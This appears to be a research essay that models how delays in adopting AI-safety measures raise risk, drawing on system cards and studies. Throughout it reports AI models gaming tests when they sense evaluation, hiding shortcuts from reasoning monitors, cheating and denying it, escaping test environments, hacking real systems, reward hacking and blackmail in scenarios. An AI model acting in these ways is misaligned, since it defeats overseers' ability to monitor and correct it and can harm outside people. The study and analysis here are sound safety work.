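Models might do well on an audit only because they recognize it as a test. Anthropic found that one of its datasets was making Claude Opus 4.5 much more aware of tests, so it removed the dataset. The finished model was less aware of tests and less misaligned. If test awareness had been hiding a lot of bad behaviour, removing the dataset should have exposed it. Leike therefore thought test awareness explained only a small part of the improvement in Anthropic's models, but he could not say whether this was true of other companies' models.

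The computer scientist Boaz Barak reached a similar but more guarded view. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Barak, 2026) sketches alignment as improving with capability, but too slowly to match the rising stakes. Barak sees little sign of models scheming or colluding with one another, which means that one model can monitor another. If models did start scheming, even measuring their alignment would be hard.

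Commenters questioned whether the sketch showed actual alignment or only the part that people can observe. Developers keep training against any misbehaviour they can detect, so their models will look increasingly aligned even if they aren't. Barak responded with more graphs, including one in which observed and actual alignment stay fairly close. In others, the two diverge because models already have hidden goals or develop them as they become more capable. Barak accepted that monitoring can miss things but thought the gap was limited, partly because people's experience of using the models agrees with the tests. A critic answered that everyday use can also miss hidden misalignment.

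Google has given an example of a model's written reasoning showing fewer signs of shortcuts while its solutions showed more. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty meant to discourage a model from taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to its written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's safety report. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but solutions that looked like shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

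If those solutions are a fair count, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number of silent ones rose from about 11 to 46. A developer that judged progress by the wording alone would have thought that shortcuts had fallen by 61% and that the stock of protection, S, had risen by 0.94. S would actually have fallen by 0.23. The run was small and contributed to no released model. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, the wording hardly changed, which suggests that the penalty caused the silence.

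Written reasoning may be getting less useful even without such accidents. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that some are weakening faster than they had expected. According to a Chinese news summary, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), models now solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, are better at leaving things out of their written reasoning when told to, and sometimes behave differently when they are monitored. AISI had no data on how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

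Asking the models is not a good substitute. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models in an AISI study cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most did not admit it when asked.

Test awareness has also become harder to dismiss since Leike wrote. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic examined the internals of Claude Mythos 5.2 during its audits and, in 43% of transcripts, linked a choice the model made to awareness of being tested. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the models' behaviour, or even in which direction.

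One small experiment gives a hint about whether partial progress carries over. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

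On a wider set of such tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with flawed scoring. After a couple of days' work, peralice tentatively thought that the model exploits weak scoring about as often as Opus 5.5 does. If so, much of the apparent improvement came from recognizing traps.

Believing that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the July incident in simulations and found that Mythos 5 often convinced itself, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence of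 misalignment even if the model thinks the situation is simulated. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they realized they were being tested.

Finding misbehaviour is therefore much more informative than not finding it. One of Barak's critics compared this to a flu test, where a positive result almost certainly means flu but a negative result doesn't rule out other illnesses. A clean audit is more reassuring the more often the audit would catch a model that was hiding something. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has dangerous hidden goals, and that an aligned model always passes. If the audit catches 90% of models with hidden goals, a pass lowers the chance to 2.4%. If it catches 50%, the chance falls only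 to 11%, and if it catches 10%, to 18%.

Researchers can estimate the catch rate by creating misaligned models, called "model organisms", and checking whether the audit exposes them. But flaws people know how to plant may be easier to find than flaws that arise in training, especially in a model smarter than its auditors. So measured alignment is reasonable evidence about crude misbehaviour in current models, but weak evidence about a capable model with a reason to hide its goals.

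### When a threshold would make partial progress worthless

Developers get only one attempt at a critical threshold, which makes success harder, but earlier work still helps. Suppose they have a 50% chance of aligning a new kind of system at each attempt. With five independent attempts, at least one succeeds 97% of the time. To match that with a single attempt, they would have to halve the chance of failure four times beforehand, and each halving would lower the risk even if they didn't reach 97%.

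How much past work helps depends on how much of it carries over. Let c be the share of the stock of protection that still works above the threshold, and suppose that crossing it with no protection would have an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The risk is then

80% × e^(−cS)

The table shows this risk for a developer with an S of 4, and the S needed to reduce it to 1.5%.

| Share that carries over | Risk of catastrophe when S is 4 | S needed for a 1.5% risk |
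|---|---|---|
| All | 1.5% | 4 |
| Half | 11% | 8 |
| A quarter | 29% | 16 |
| A tenth | 54% | 40 |
| None | 80% | No amount is enough |

In every row but the last, the threshold only raises the standard, as a ceiling on hazard does. In the last row, where a tenth of the progress carries over, the standard may be too high for any developer to meet in time.

Partial progress would be worthless only if three conditions held. First, c would have to be zero. Second, there would have to be no serious dangers below the threshold, since partial measures can reduce those even if they fail above it. Third, the work would have to be of no use in deciding whether to cross the threshold. This third condition is hard to satisfy, because research that shows where current methods fail could persuade developers to stop short of the threshold, even if it never produced a method that worked beyond it.

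Progress could do harm if it raised confidence without lowering the risk. A developer with an S of 4 that assumed all its progress carried over would expect a risk of 1.5%. If only a tenth of it carried over, the true risk would be 54%, and the developer might cross a threshold it would otherwise have avoided. Tests that overstate alignment make this mistake more likely.

The evidence doesn't establish a value for c. Leike's fix lasted through several generations of models, which shows that c can be well above zero when the steps are small and people can still check the results. Nobody has measured c across the change that worries Hubinger and Greenblatt, which is models starting to do work that people cannot check. Even so, Greenblatt thinks international coordination and heavy investment in safety could bring the existential risk from misalignment down to 7%, which would be impossible if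 none of the earlier work carried over.

If c is positive but small, developers would need far more protection before crossing than they have needed for any system so far. As in the deadline model, all of that protection would have to be in use by then.

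## What adoption lag means when improvements keep arriving

Safety knowledge that researchers have but engineers have not yet put to use does not make crossing a critical threshold safer. The amount of this undeployed protection depends on the adoption lag and on how improvements arrive.

If alignment has one complete solution, adoption lag moves the single date on which all the protection is deployed, as in the deadline formula. This model suits a method that is useless until it is finished and then covers everything, as a comprehensive theory of alignment might. It doesn't suit a series of partial measures, because new ones keep arriving. For those, a modeller can assume either a steady flow of measures that each lower the hazard a little, or a set of measures that are all necessary.

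### A steady flow of improvements

Suppose research adds r units a month to the stock of protection, and each unit takes m months to reach frontier systems. After t months researchers have produced r·t units. The systems contain only what researchers had produced m months earlier, which is r·(t − m). The undeployed protection is therefore

r·t − r·(t − m) = r·m

This amount stays the same however long the research continues. Since each unit of protection multiplies the hazard by e^(−1), the missing units multiply it by

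e^(r·m)

The hazard falls at the same rate as it would without a lag, but it stays e^(r·m) times as high, where r is the amount research adds each month and m is the lag in months. If research adds 0.1 units a month and the lag is seven months, 0.7 units are always undeployed and the hazard is about twice what existing knowledge would allow.

The product r·m is an example of Little's law, a theorem about queues. Under this law, the average number of items in a system equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one spends there. If 20 customers an hour enter a shop and stay for half an hour on average, the shop contains 10 customers on average.

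*Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) gives a short proof. Suppose N customers visit a shop during a day of T hours and spend a total of A hours there. The average number present is A/T, the arrival rate is N/T and the average stay is A/N. Multiplying the last two gives the first. The law works because each customer in the shop counts towards the number present while also adding to the total time spent there.

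If researchers finish four safety measures a month and each takes three months to reach frontier systems, twelve are always on the way. This relationship holds whatever order engineers handle them in. Little notes that when the arrival rate is fixed, the only way to reduce the number waiting is to reduce the average wait.

Some safety measures protect more than others, so the average lag has to give them more weight. Little describes a more general version of the law that allows this weighting. Suppose that each month researchers find nine small measures worth 0.005 units each, which take one month to adopt, and one large measure worth 0.045, which takes eleven. The plain average lag is two months, which would put the hazard at 1.2 times what it could be. But half of the protection comes from the large measure, so the weighted average is six months and the hazard is 1.7 times what it could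 be.

Economists use the same model for the spread of technology. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010), better production methods appear continuously, but a country uses only those at least D years old. A 2008 draft by Comin and Hobijn derives the country's productivity at time t as a constant times e^(γ(t − D)), where γ is the rate at which new methods improve. Two countries with different lags grow equally fast, but the one with the longer lag stays behind. If new methods improved by 2% a year, a ten-year lag would keep productivity 18% below what the newest methods allow.

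The same lag matters more when research is faster. If AI agents sped up safety research from 0.086 units a month to 0.86 and the lag stayed at three months, undeployed protection would rise from 0.26 units to 2.6. The hazard would still fall much faster than before, but it would be 13 times as high as it would be if everything already known were deployed, up from 1.3 times before the speed-up.

The lag might also grow. If researchers produce 0.20 units a month and engineers can install only 0.15, the backlog grows by 0.05 units every month and each new measure waits longer than the last. Overload can also slow the work itself. Little reports a server test in which response times climbed steeply as the load approached about 18 requests a second, after which the server essentially dropped further requests. He attributes this to the effort of keeping track of a long queue. A safety team with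 hundreds of promising methods to compare could have a similar problem.

### The cost of lag in Gan's scenario

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, safety knowledge protects every system as soon as researchers have it. Gan does not calculate the effect of a lag, so the figures below extend the paper's scenario. They are based on its research rate of 0.086 units of safety knowledge a month, with each unit put to use the same number of months late. The last column gives the results if the risk without a lag is 25% instead of 75%.

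| Adoption lag | Undeployed protection | Hazard relative to no lag | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if the risk without a lag is 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 1 month | 0.09 | 1.09 | 78% | 27% |
| 3 months | 0.26 | 1.29 | 83% | 31% |
| 6 months | 0.52 | 1.68 | 90% | 38% |
| 12 months | 1.03 | 2.81 | 98% | 54% |

A three-month lag multiplies the cumulative hazard of 1.386 by about 1.29, raising it to about 1.79, which gives a probability of 1 − e^(−1.79), or 83%. The exact figure is slightly lower because the scenario starts with no safety knowledge, so the full backlog takes three months to build up. The difference is very small because hardly any of the danger falls in those months.

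The table assumes that the original 75% includes no lag. But the AI Futures Project, which gave that number as an example, may have been thinking of real developers, who always take some time to adopt a method. If the 75% already includes a three-month lag, removing the lag would lower the risk to 66%.

An adoption lag reduces the value of late discoveries most, because a larger share of the remaining hazard falls before developers can use them. In the 18-month scenario, a small measure found at the start loses about 1% of its value to a three-month lag. A measure found at month 12 loses 15%, and one found at month 15 loses everything because the scenario ends before anyone can use it. This strengthens Gan's case for doing safety research early.

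When improvements keep arriving, every month of lag adds to the risk, whereas in the deadline model a lag does harm only if dangerous AI arrives while developers are adopting the solution. With a three-month lag, systems at the end of the scenario contain 15 months' worth of research. Cutting the lag by one month would add another month's worth, as would making research 6.7% more productive throughout. Under Gan's assumption of diminishing returns, developers would have to raise safety's share of computing power from 5% to about 6.4% to get that much extra research.

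All of this depends on the assumed research rate. If safety research removed 2% of the later hazard each month instead of 8.3%, a six-month lag would raise the hazard by 13% instead of 68%.

### When lags vary or nobody knows them

Adoption lags differ from one measure to the next, but with a steady flow of many small measures, the amount of undeployed protection depends only on the average lag. If half of the protection reaches frontier systems immediately and half takes six months, the undeployed amount is half of r × 6, or 3r, the same as if all of it took three months. More generally, protection that researchers found u months ago is still undeployed if its lag is longer than u. Adding up the undeployed share over every value of u gives the average lag.

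This no longer holds if the pace of research changes. *The Physics of the Mt/G/∞ Queue* shows that when every item starts service as soon as it arrives, more variable service times leave fewer items in the system if arrivals are speeding up and more items if arrivals are slowing down.

Suppose the output of safety research doubles every six months. If every measure takes six months to adopt, the protection not yet in use equals 4.3 months of research at the current rate. If half the measures are adopted immediately and the other half take twelve months, it equals 3.2 months. The second figure is lower because half of the protection from the most recent and productive months is already in use, and much of what is still waiting dates from when research was slower.

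Uncertainty about a lag that all measures share, by contrast, raises the expected hazard above what a known lag with the same mean would give. Suppose one bottleneck determines the lag for everything, and it is equally likely to be zero or six months. In Gan's scenario the hazard is then either 1 or 1.68 times its value without a lag, for an average of 1.34. A lag known to be three months would give 1.29. Each extra month multiplies a hazard that the earlier months have already raised, so going from three months to six increases the hazard more than going from three months to zero reduces it.

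Uncertainty about the lag doesn't always raise the probability of catastrophe. With a starting risk of 75%, the uncertain lag gives an average risk of 82.5%, slightly less than the 83.3% from a lag known to be three months, because a probability that high has little room to rise. With a starting risk of 25%, the uncertain lag is worse, at 31.5% against 31.1%. The effect reverses at a cumulative hazard of about 1, or a 63% chance of catastrophe.

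### When every measure is necessary

The steady-flow model gives credit for whatever has arrived. If success requires several measures together, it has to wait for the last one. Suppose developers need five measures before a dangerous system is released, and each has an 80% chance of being ready in time, independently of the others. On average four of the five will be ready, but the chance that all of them will be is

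0.8⁵ = 0.33

To have an 80% chance of getting all five, developers would need each one to be 95.6% likely to arrive in time.

The chance that all five measures arrive on time also depends on whether their delays are independent. If they all depend on the same training run, they may be on time or late together, and the chance of success could be as high as 80%. If a shared team can finish one only by neglecting another, the chance could be below 33%. Delays that occur together therefore improve the odds when every measure is necessary, although safeguards against a single failure work better when they don't fail together.

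The best way to reduce the lag also differs between the two models. Suppose five equally valuable measures take 2, 3, 4, 5 and 12 months to adopt. The average lag is 5.2 months, and adopting the four fastest immediately would reduce it to 2.4. In the steady-flow model, that removes more than half of the undeployed protection. If all five measures are necessary, it doesn't shorten the wait, because the slowest still takes 12 months. Halving the slowest lag would cut the wait to six months.

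Waiting for the last measure can take much longer than the average lag, even if no measure is unusually difficult. If each of five measures has an average lag of three months and the same chance of being finished each month, however long engineers have already worked on it, the last one arrives after about 6.8 months on average.

Whether a measure is necessary is often a matter of degree. Suppose five kinds of failure contribute equally to the hazard, and each has a measure that removes 90% of its share. With all five measures in use, 10% of the original hazard remains. If one is late, 28% remains, which is nearly three times as much but still far less than with no protection. The stricter model fits when a single unprotected failure would almost certainly lead to catastrophe.

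A safeguard may need several parts to work. A monitor that watches AI agents, for example, needs logs of what they do, a program that recognizes dangerous actions, and people who respond to the alarms. If any one of these is missing, the monitor protects nobody. A modeller can therefore treat the lag of a safeguard's slowest part as the lag of the whole safeguard, then use the average lag across safeguards to estimate how much available protection has not been deployed.

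### Measures that stronger models outgrow

So far a measure that arrives late still works forever. If models outgrow it W months after researchers found it, and its adoption lag is L months, it protects frontier systems for only W − L months. The share of its possible protection that people receive is

(W − L) / W

or nothing if L is longer than W. This assumes that the measure is equally valuable in every month of its useful life.

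| Useful life from discovery | 3-month lag | 6-month lag | 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 12 months | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| 24 months | 88% | 75% | 50% |
| 60 months | 95% | 90% | 80% |

A limited useful life also stops protection from growing once old measures expire as fast as new ones come into use. Protection in frontier systems then stays at r·(W − m) units, where r is the research rate, W is the useful life and m is the adoption lag. At Gan's research rate, measures that last 24 months and take six to adopt would hold protection at 1.55 units, which cuts the hazard by 79%. If faster AI progress shortened their life to 12 months, protection would fall to 0.52 units and the cut to 40%. In both cases, the lag would make the hazard 1.68 times what it would be if every measure that still works were already in use, but the shorter life would leave fewer working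 measures to adopt.

How long an alignment measure stays useful depends on how AI changes as well as how fast. Daniel Paleka, commenting on a post by johnswentworth, argued that methods for understanding transformers, the design behind today's language models, might fail completely on another design. If so, a developer that switched designs could lose several years' worth of measures at once, including some its engineers were still installing.

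Part of a method's useful life may have passed before most developers hear of it. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, found that the median paper tested models about 10 points behind the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That is roughly ten months of progress, since the frontier was rising by about 12.5 points a year. If a safeguard stopped working on models 20 points stronger than those in such a paper, half of its useful life would already have passed. The audit covers AI evaluation in general, though, so papers on safety methods may be more or less up to date.

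Knowledge can also lose its value gradually. In the version of Gan's scenario where half of that value remains at the end, knowledge that sits unused for the first three months loses about 3% of its value. It loses 29% over roughly the last three months, when capability rises through the upper half of its range. Developers whose adoption lag stays the same could therefore lose more and more protection because models are improving faster.

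### Where the time goes

Adoption lag is made up of several delays, each with a different remedy. Little's law applies to each stage, so the protection waiting at a stage equals the research rate multiplied by the average time spent there. The durations below are invented, and the research rate comes from Gan.

| Stage | Average time | Protection waiting there | Effect on the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
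| Recognizing that the method works | 2 months | 0.17 | × 1.19 |
| Engineering | 3 months | 0.26 | × 1.29 |
| Waiting for the next training run | 2 months | 0.17 | × 1.19 |
| Testing and release | 1 month | 0.09 | × 1.09 |
| Spread to other developers | 4 months | 0.34 | × 1.41 |

The first developer to adopt lags by 8 months, which doubles its hazard. The others lag by 12 months, which multiplies theirs by 2.8.

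It is often unclear when a method was discovered. In a comment on johnswentworth's post, jacob_cannell pointed out that researchers had worked out the basic principles of aerodynamics decades before the Wright brothers' experiments. The aeroplane's adoption lag was decades long if measured from those principles, but much shorter if measured from the first design that flew. For AI safety, a reasonable starting point is the first evidence that a method works on a realistic model. Developers may still need months to notice the evidence, repeat the experiment and agree that the method is worth adopting.

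johnswentworth's estimate of at most about 18 months, and probably under six, is mainly about the **engineering** stage. It is meant to apply at any given time, so it describes a continuing lag like m rather than a single wait. In Gan's scenario, a six-month lag would raise the risk to 90%. With an 18-month lag, nothing researchers learned during the scenario would be in use before it ended, and the risk would be 99.6%.

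The steady-flow model partly supports johnswentworth's conclusion that the arrival date of AGI matters little as long as AGI is further away than the lag. About 90% of the extra hazard from a six-month lag comes in the last six months of Gan's scenario, so a developer could tolerate the lag for the first year if it then eliminated it. But the developer would need to know that the dangerous period was about to start, and to install six months' worth of accumulated measures very quickly while keeping up with new ones. Practising on current systems would reduce both the backlog and the risk of a surprise.

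Another commenter asked whether AI might automate a growing share of deployment work. johnswentworth agreed that faster implementation would further shorten the period over which arrival dates matter. Automation would reduce undeployed protection only if it sped up adoption by a larger factor than it sped up research. If research became ten times as fast and adoption only five times as fast, undeployed protection (r·m) would double.

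Engineers can add some safeguards, such as monitors and filters, to a system that is already in use. A method that changes how a model learns has to wait until the developer next trains or retrains a model. If suitable runs start every four months, a method that is ready at a random time waits two months on average, plus the length of the run. Irregular schedules lengthen the average wait. If the gaps alternate between two and ten months, runs still start every six months on average, but the average wait for a run to start is 4.3 months instead of three, because a method is more likely to be finished during a long gap.

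Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that outside testing before release is voluntary for companies, and that testers complain of having too little time. Outside tests therefore probably cause little of the present lag. Longer tests would delay the safety measures built into a new model, but they would also delay the model's dangers. A developer could reduce this trade-off by adding the new measures to its existing models during the tests.

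Adoption lag includes the time safeguards take to spread between developers, because one developer's safeguards don't protect people from another developer's system. Suppose three developers would each contribute a third of the hazard if none had a lag, and that their lags are 3, 3 and 12 months. Using the average lag of six months gives a hazard 1.68 times what it would be with no lag. Calculating each developer's hazard separately gives the correct figure of 1.80, with the slowest developer accounting for more than half of the total. In the steady-flow model, lags can safely be averaged across measures, but averaging them across developers understates the hazard because it obscures how much the slowest developer contributes.

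Sharing a method can shorten this stage, but developers with different models, tools and training schedules still have to repeat some of the engineering and wait for their own next training run. If a developer keeps a method secret, the others have to rediscover it, so their delay includes research as well as adoption.

### First use and full use

The date a developer first uses a method is a poor measure of how much the method protects. Comin and Hobijn distinguish the extensive margin of adoption (whether and when a country starts using a technology) from the intensive margin (how much it uses the technology afterwards). A developer might install a monitor in March but apply it to only a tenth of its agents' work for the rest of the year.

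Suppose the monitor prevents 90% of a certain kind of harm wherever it runs. At full coverage it leaves 10% of the hazard, which is worth 2.3 units of protection. At half coverage it leaves 55%, which is worth 0.6 units. Half coverage therefore gives about a quarter of the protection, and the rest comes as the developer extends the monitor to the remaining work.

In Comin and Hobijn's model, a business adopts a new method once the expected profits cover a fixed cost, which is higher for the newest methods. A larger market raises the cost and the profits equally, so it doesn't change the date of adoption, but it does increase how much people use the method afterwards. Barriers that raise the cost lengthen the lag. Safety measures face another obstacle: much of the benefit goes to people other than the developer who pays, so a developer that considered only its own profits would wait longer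 than would be best for everyone.

Gaps in adoption dates can also narrow while gaps in use widen. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopted new technologies but falling further behind in how much they used them. Similarly, if every AI developer announced the same safeguard within a month of each other, the adoption lag might seem to have disappeared even though some of them hardly used it.

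One solution is to express the amount of use as a delay. In *World Technology Usage Lags*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito calculated how many years earlier the United States had reached other countries' level of use for each of ten technologies. The same method could work for AI safety. Suppose the leading developer monitored half of its agents' work in June and all of it in December. Another developer that reached half in December would have a usage lag of six months, even if both had started monitoring on the same day.

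Comin and Hobijn estimate that countries adopted the 15 technologies in their study an average of 45 years after their invention, and that they adopted newer ones faster. That average is no guide to AI safety, because the study covers up to two centuries and includes technologies that need expensive equipment, such as steel production and electricity. A software safeguard needs much less equipment, and only a few companies build frontier systems. But lags for the same technology varied considerably between countries, so one developer's fast adoption of a safeguard may be weak evidence of how quickly the others will adopt it.

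Developers never adopt some measures. If they never adopt a tenth of the protection that researchers produce, the missing amount grows every month. At Gan's research rate, it reaches 0.52 units after five years, as much as would be missing from a six-month delay in adopting every measure. An average over only the adopted measures would omit this loss.

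## How long safety measures have taken to reach frontier systems

Measuring adoption lag requires combining evidence from research papers and system cards, the reports in which developers describe how they trained and tested a model. The table does this for seven safety measures. Each lag runs from a measure's first publication to its first documented use in a released frontier system.

| Measure | First publication | First documented use | Lag | Other developers |
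|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human preferences | June 2017 | OpenAI's InstructGPT, January 2022 | 55 months | Now standard |
| Constitutional AI | December 2022 | Anthropic's Claude, March 2023 | 3 months | Common |
| Deliberative alignment | December 2024 | OpenAI's o1, December 2024 | About zero | Common |
| Constitutional classifiers | January 2025 | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 4 months | Related monitors at Google and OpenAI |
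| Inoculation prompting | October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, May 2025 | −5 months | Unclear |
| Activation probes against misuse | 2025 | Google's Gemini, by January 2026 | At most a year | OpenAI, by August 2026 |
| Training on text about well-behaved AI | January 2026 | Claude, by May 2026 | At most 4 months | Unclear |

The first four rows use commonly cited dates, which need checking before anyone relies on a difference of a month or two. Learning from human preferences trains a model to produce the kind of output people prefer when they compare its outputs. Constitutional AI replaces much of that human feedback with feedback from an AI that follows written principles. Deliberative alignment teaches a model its developer's safety rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers. Constitutional classifiers are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers.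 *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) describes constitutional AI and deliberative alignment as common at frontier laboratories, but does not give the dates when each laboratory started using them.

If we use upper limits for the lags that nobody can date exactly, the median lag is 4 months and the mean is about 10 months. The mean depends heavily on the start dates chosen. Simple probes have existed since 2016, and counting from then would raise their lag to more than nine years and the mean to about two years, but the median would still be 4 months.

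Much of the longest lag in the table came before learning from human preferences was ready to be adopted in language models. When researchers tested the method on video games and simulated robots in 2017, no language model was yet worth correcting this way, and they still had to adapt the method to text. Counting from 2020, when they showed that it produced better summaries, the lag is about 16 months.

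Five of the seven lags are shorter than six months, which fits johnswentworth's guess about how long a capable team needs. But the table includes only measures that a developer adopted.

### Research that looks like adoption

Google's probes are an example of a method that seemed finished but still needed research before engineers could use it. A probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally while processing a request. The model computes these numbers anyway, so the only extra computation is running the probe. Having a second language model of similar ability check every request could double the cost of the service.

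*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes meant to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks. Existing designs worked on short prompts but failed on long ones, where a harmful passage may be a small part of the text. Training on long prompts would have cost more than ten times as much, so the team designed probes that respond to the most suspicious passage rather than averaging over the whole prompt.

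The selected probe made fewer errors than a language model doing the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Errors fell further when a language model handled the 8% of cases where the probe's result was uncertain, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. These findings informed the probes that Google put into Gemini. Measuring from 2016 would count all of this work as adoption lag, although the earlier probes could not have done the job.

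### Retraining a model or adding a safeguard

The blackmail that Leike describes shows how long a fix can take when it has to wait for the next model. Anthropic published its *System Card* for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in May 2025. According to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), these were the first Claude models whose alignment Anthropic assessed during training. The assessment found several problems, including the blackmail.

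At first, the team didn't know what caused the behaviour. It now mainly blames a gap in the safety training, nearly all of which consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. This training had been enough for chatbots but not for agents.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, the first model with a blackmail rate near zero, came out in September 2025, about four months after the Claude 4 models. It was trained on artificial dilemmas that resembled the blackmail test, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had broader training and came out in November. The lag was about four months for the narrow fix and about six for the better one.

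Kutasov and colleagues also describe experiments on Sonnet 4 that suggest the better fix took longer because the team had to find out which training data worked, as well as train a new model. Training on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted temptation lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A dataset in which the assistant advised users about their own dilemmas worked equally well with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model did better on a wider audit.

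Engineers can add a safeguard faster when it sits outside the model. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by 31 August the company had built and deployed a classifier that recognizes attempts to escape a test environment. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

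Urgency explains part of the difference. Anthropic had paused some of its own work and had a strong reason to finish quickly, while the blackmail had occurred only in fictional scenarios. The classifier was also quicker to deploy because it didn't require training a new Claude model.

The classifier took longer to reach training runs. A model that learns from rewards might learn to evade any monitor that affects those rewards, so Anthropic built a modified version of the classifier that would not encourage evasion. Meanwhile, higher-risk training environments stayed paused for several weeks, and some still needed manual review or a newer classifier at the end of August.

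Retraining can also be quick if developers notice a problem early. In February 2026 Anthropic saw signs of reward hacking during the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. The company discarded three days of training, changed the environments responsible and resumed from an earlier version of the model. It had detected Claude 3.7 Sonnet's tendency to reward hack only late in training.

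By spring 2026 Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could check them. It froze changes to these environments for about a month, which let reviewers catch up, and rebuilt the review process. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks. Some flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have because human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of the automated warnings.

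### Why cheap methods spread

Tice and colleagues argue that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique if it is simple to implement and barely reduces a model's general abilities. They recommend designing techniques to fit into existing training pipelines.

Alignment pretraining adds text about AI systems behaving well to the text a model is trained on before it learns to be an assistant. Its developers trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and gave them scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option. The ordinary model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time, compared with 9% for a model whose training text included roughly 1% synthetic documents about well-behaved AI.

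Developers can add these documents late in pretraining. After further training as assistants, models trained on the documents throughout pretraining chose the misaligned option 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for models trained on them only in the final 1% of pretraining. A developer could therefore try the method on an existing model without repeating months of pretraining.

The method lowered average scores on seven benchmarks of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. Tice and colleagues consider this a small loss and expect to reduce it. A company competing for customers might disagree, because the ordinary model averaged only 49%. The models were far smaller than frontier systems, and the scenarios offered only two answers.

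Other measures in the table also required little extra work or computation, for similar reasons. Inoculation prompting changes a few sentences in the training prompts, and a probe reuses calculations the model has already made. Such methods may be overrepresented in the record, which would make its short lags a poor guide to how quickly developers would adopt a more demanding method they needed for much stronger systems.

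Developers will sometimes accept more burdensome safety measures after a serious failure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watches. OpenAI introduced it after an incident in July 2026. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in this incident OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked another company. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment. Developers may therefore adopt a burdensome measure soon after an incident but take much longer if nothing visible goes wrong.

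### Methods from inside and outside the laboratories

Laboratories have an advantage in adopting their own methods. The people who invent a method can discuss it with the engineers who will install it, and they know which models the laboratory plans to train. The laboratory also chooses when to publish, so it can use a method before anybody else hears of it.

Inoculation prompting is an example. Suppose a developer trains a model on programming problems whose example solutions cheat by passing only the visible tests. The model may learn to cheat on other problems too. With inoculation prompting, the training prompt asks for a solution that cheats, so the model is less likely to cheat when a prompt doesn't ask for it. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested this on small models in four settings, including one that taught flattery and one that taught abusive replies.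 The method reduced the unwanted behaviour in all four, with little loss of the skills the training was meant to teach.

The team, which included researchers from Anthropic and the safety group Redwood Research, published the method in October 2025. But according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, the company had used the method since it trained Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, which it released in May. The lag is −5 months because it is measured from publication, which came at least five months after the invention. For other developers, those months were part of the delay.

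Anthropic credits Tan and colleagues with studying the idea at the same time and proposing its name. Secrecy delays a competitor less if somebody else soon publishes the same discovery.

Researchers outside frontier laboratories cannot install a method in a frontier system, and they often cannot test it on one. Tice and colleagues, most of whom work at universities or the research group Geodesic Research, used roughly 20,000 hours of chip time on each of their models. They left out several kinds of training that frontier laboratories use, partly to keep the experiment manageable. A frontier developer would have to repeat the work on its own models before trusting the result.

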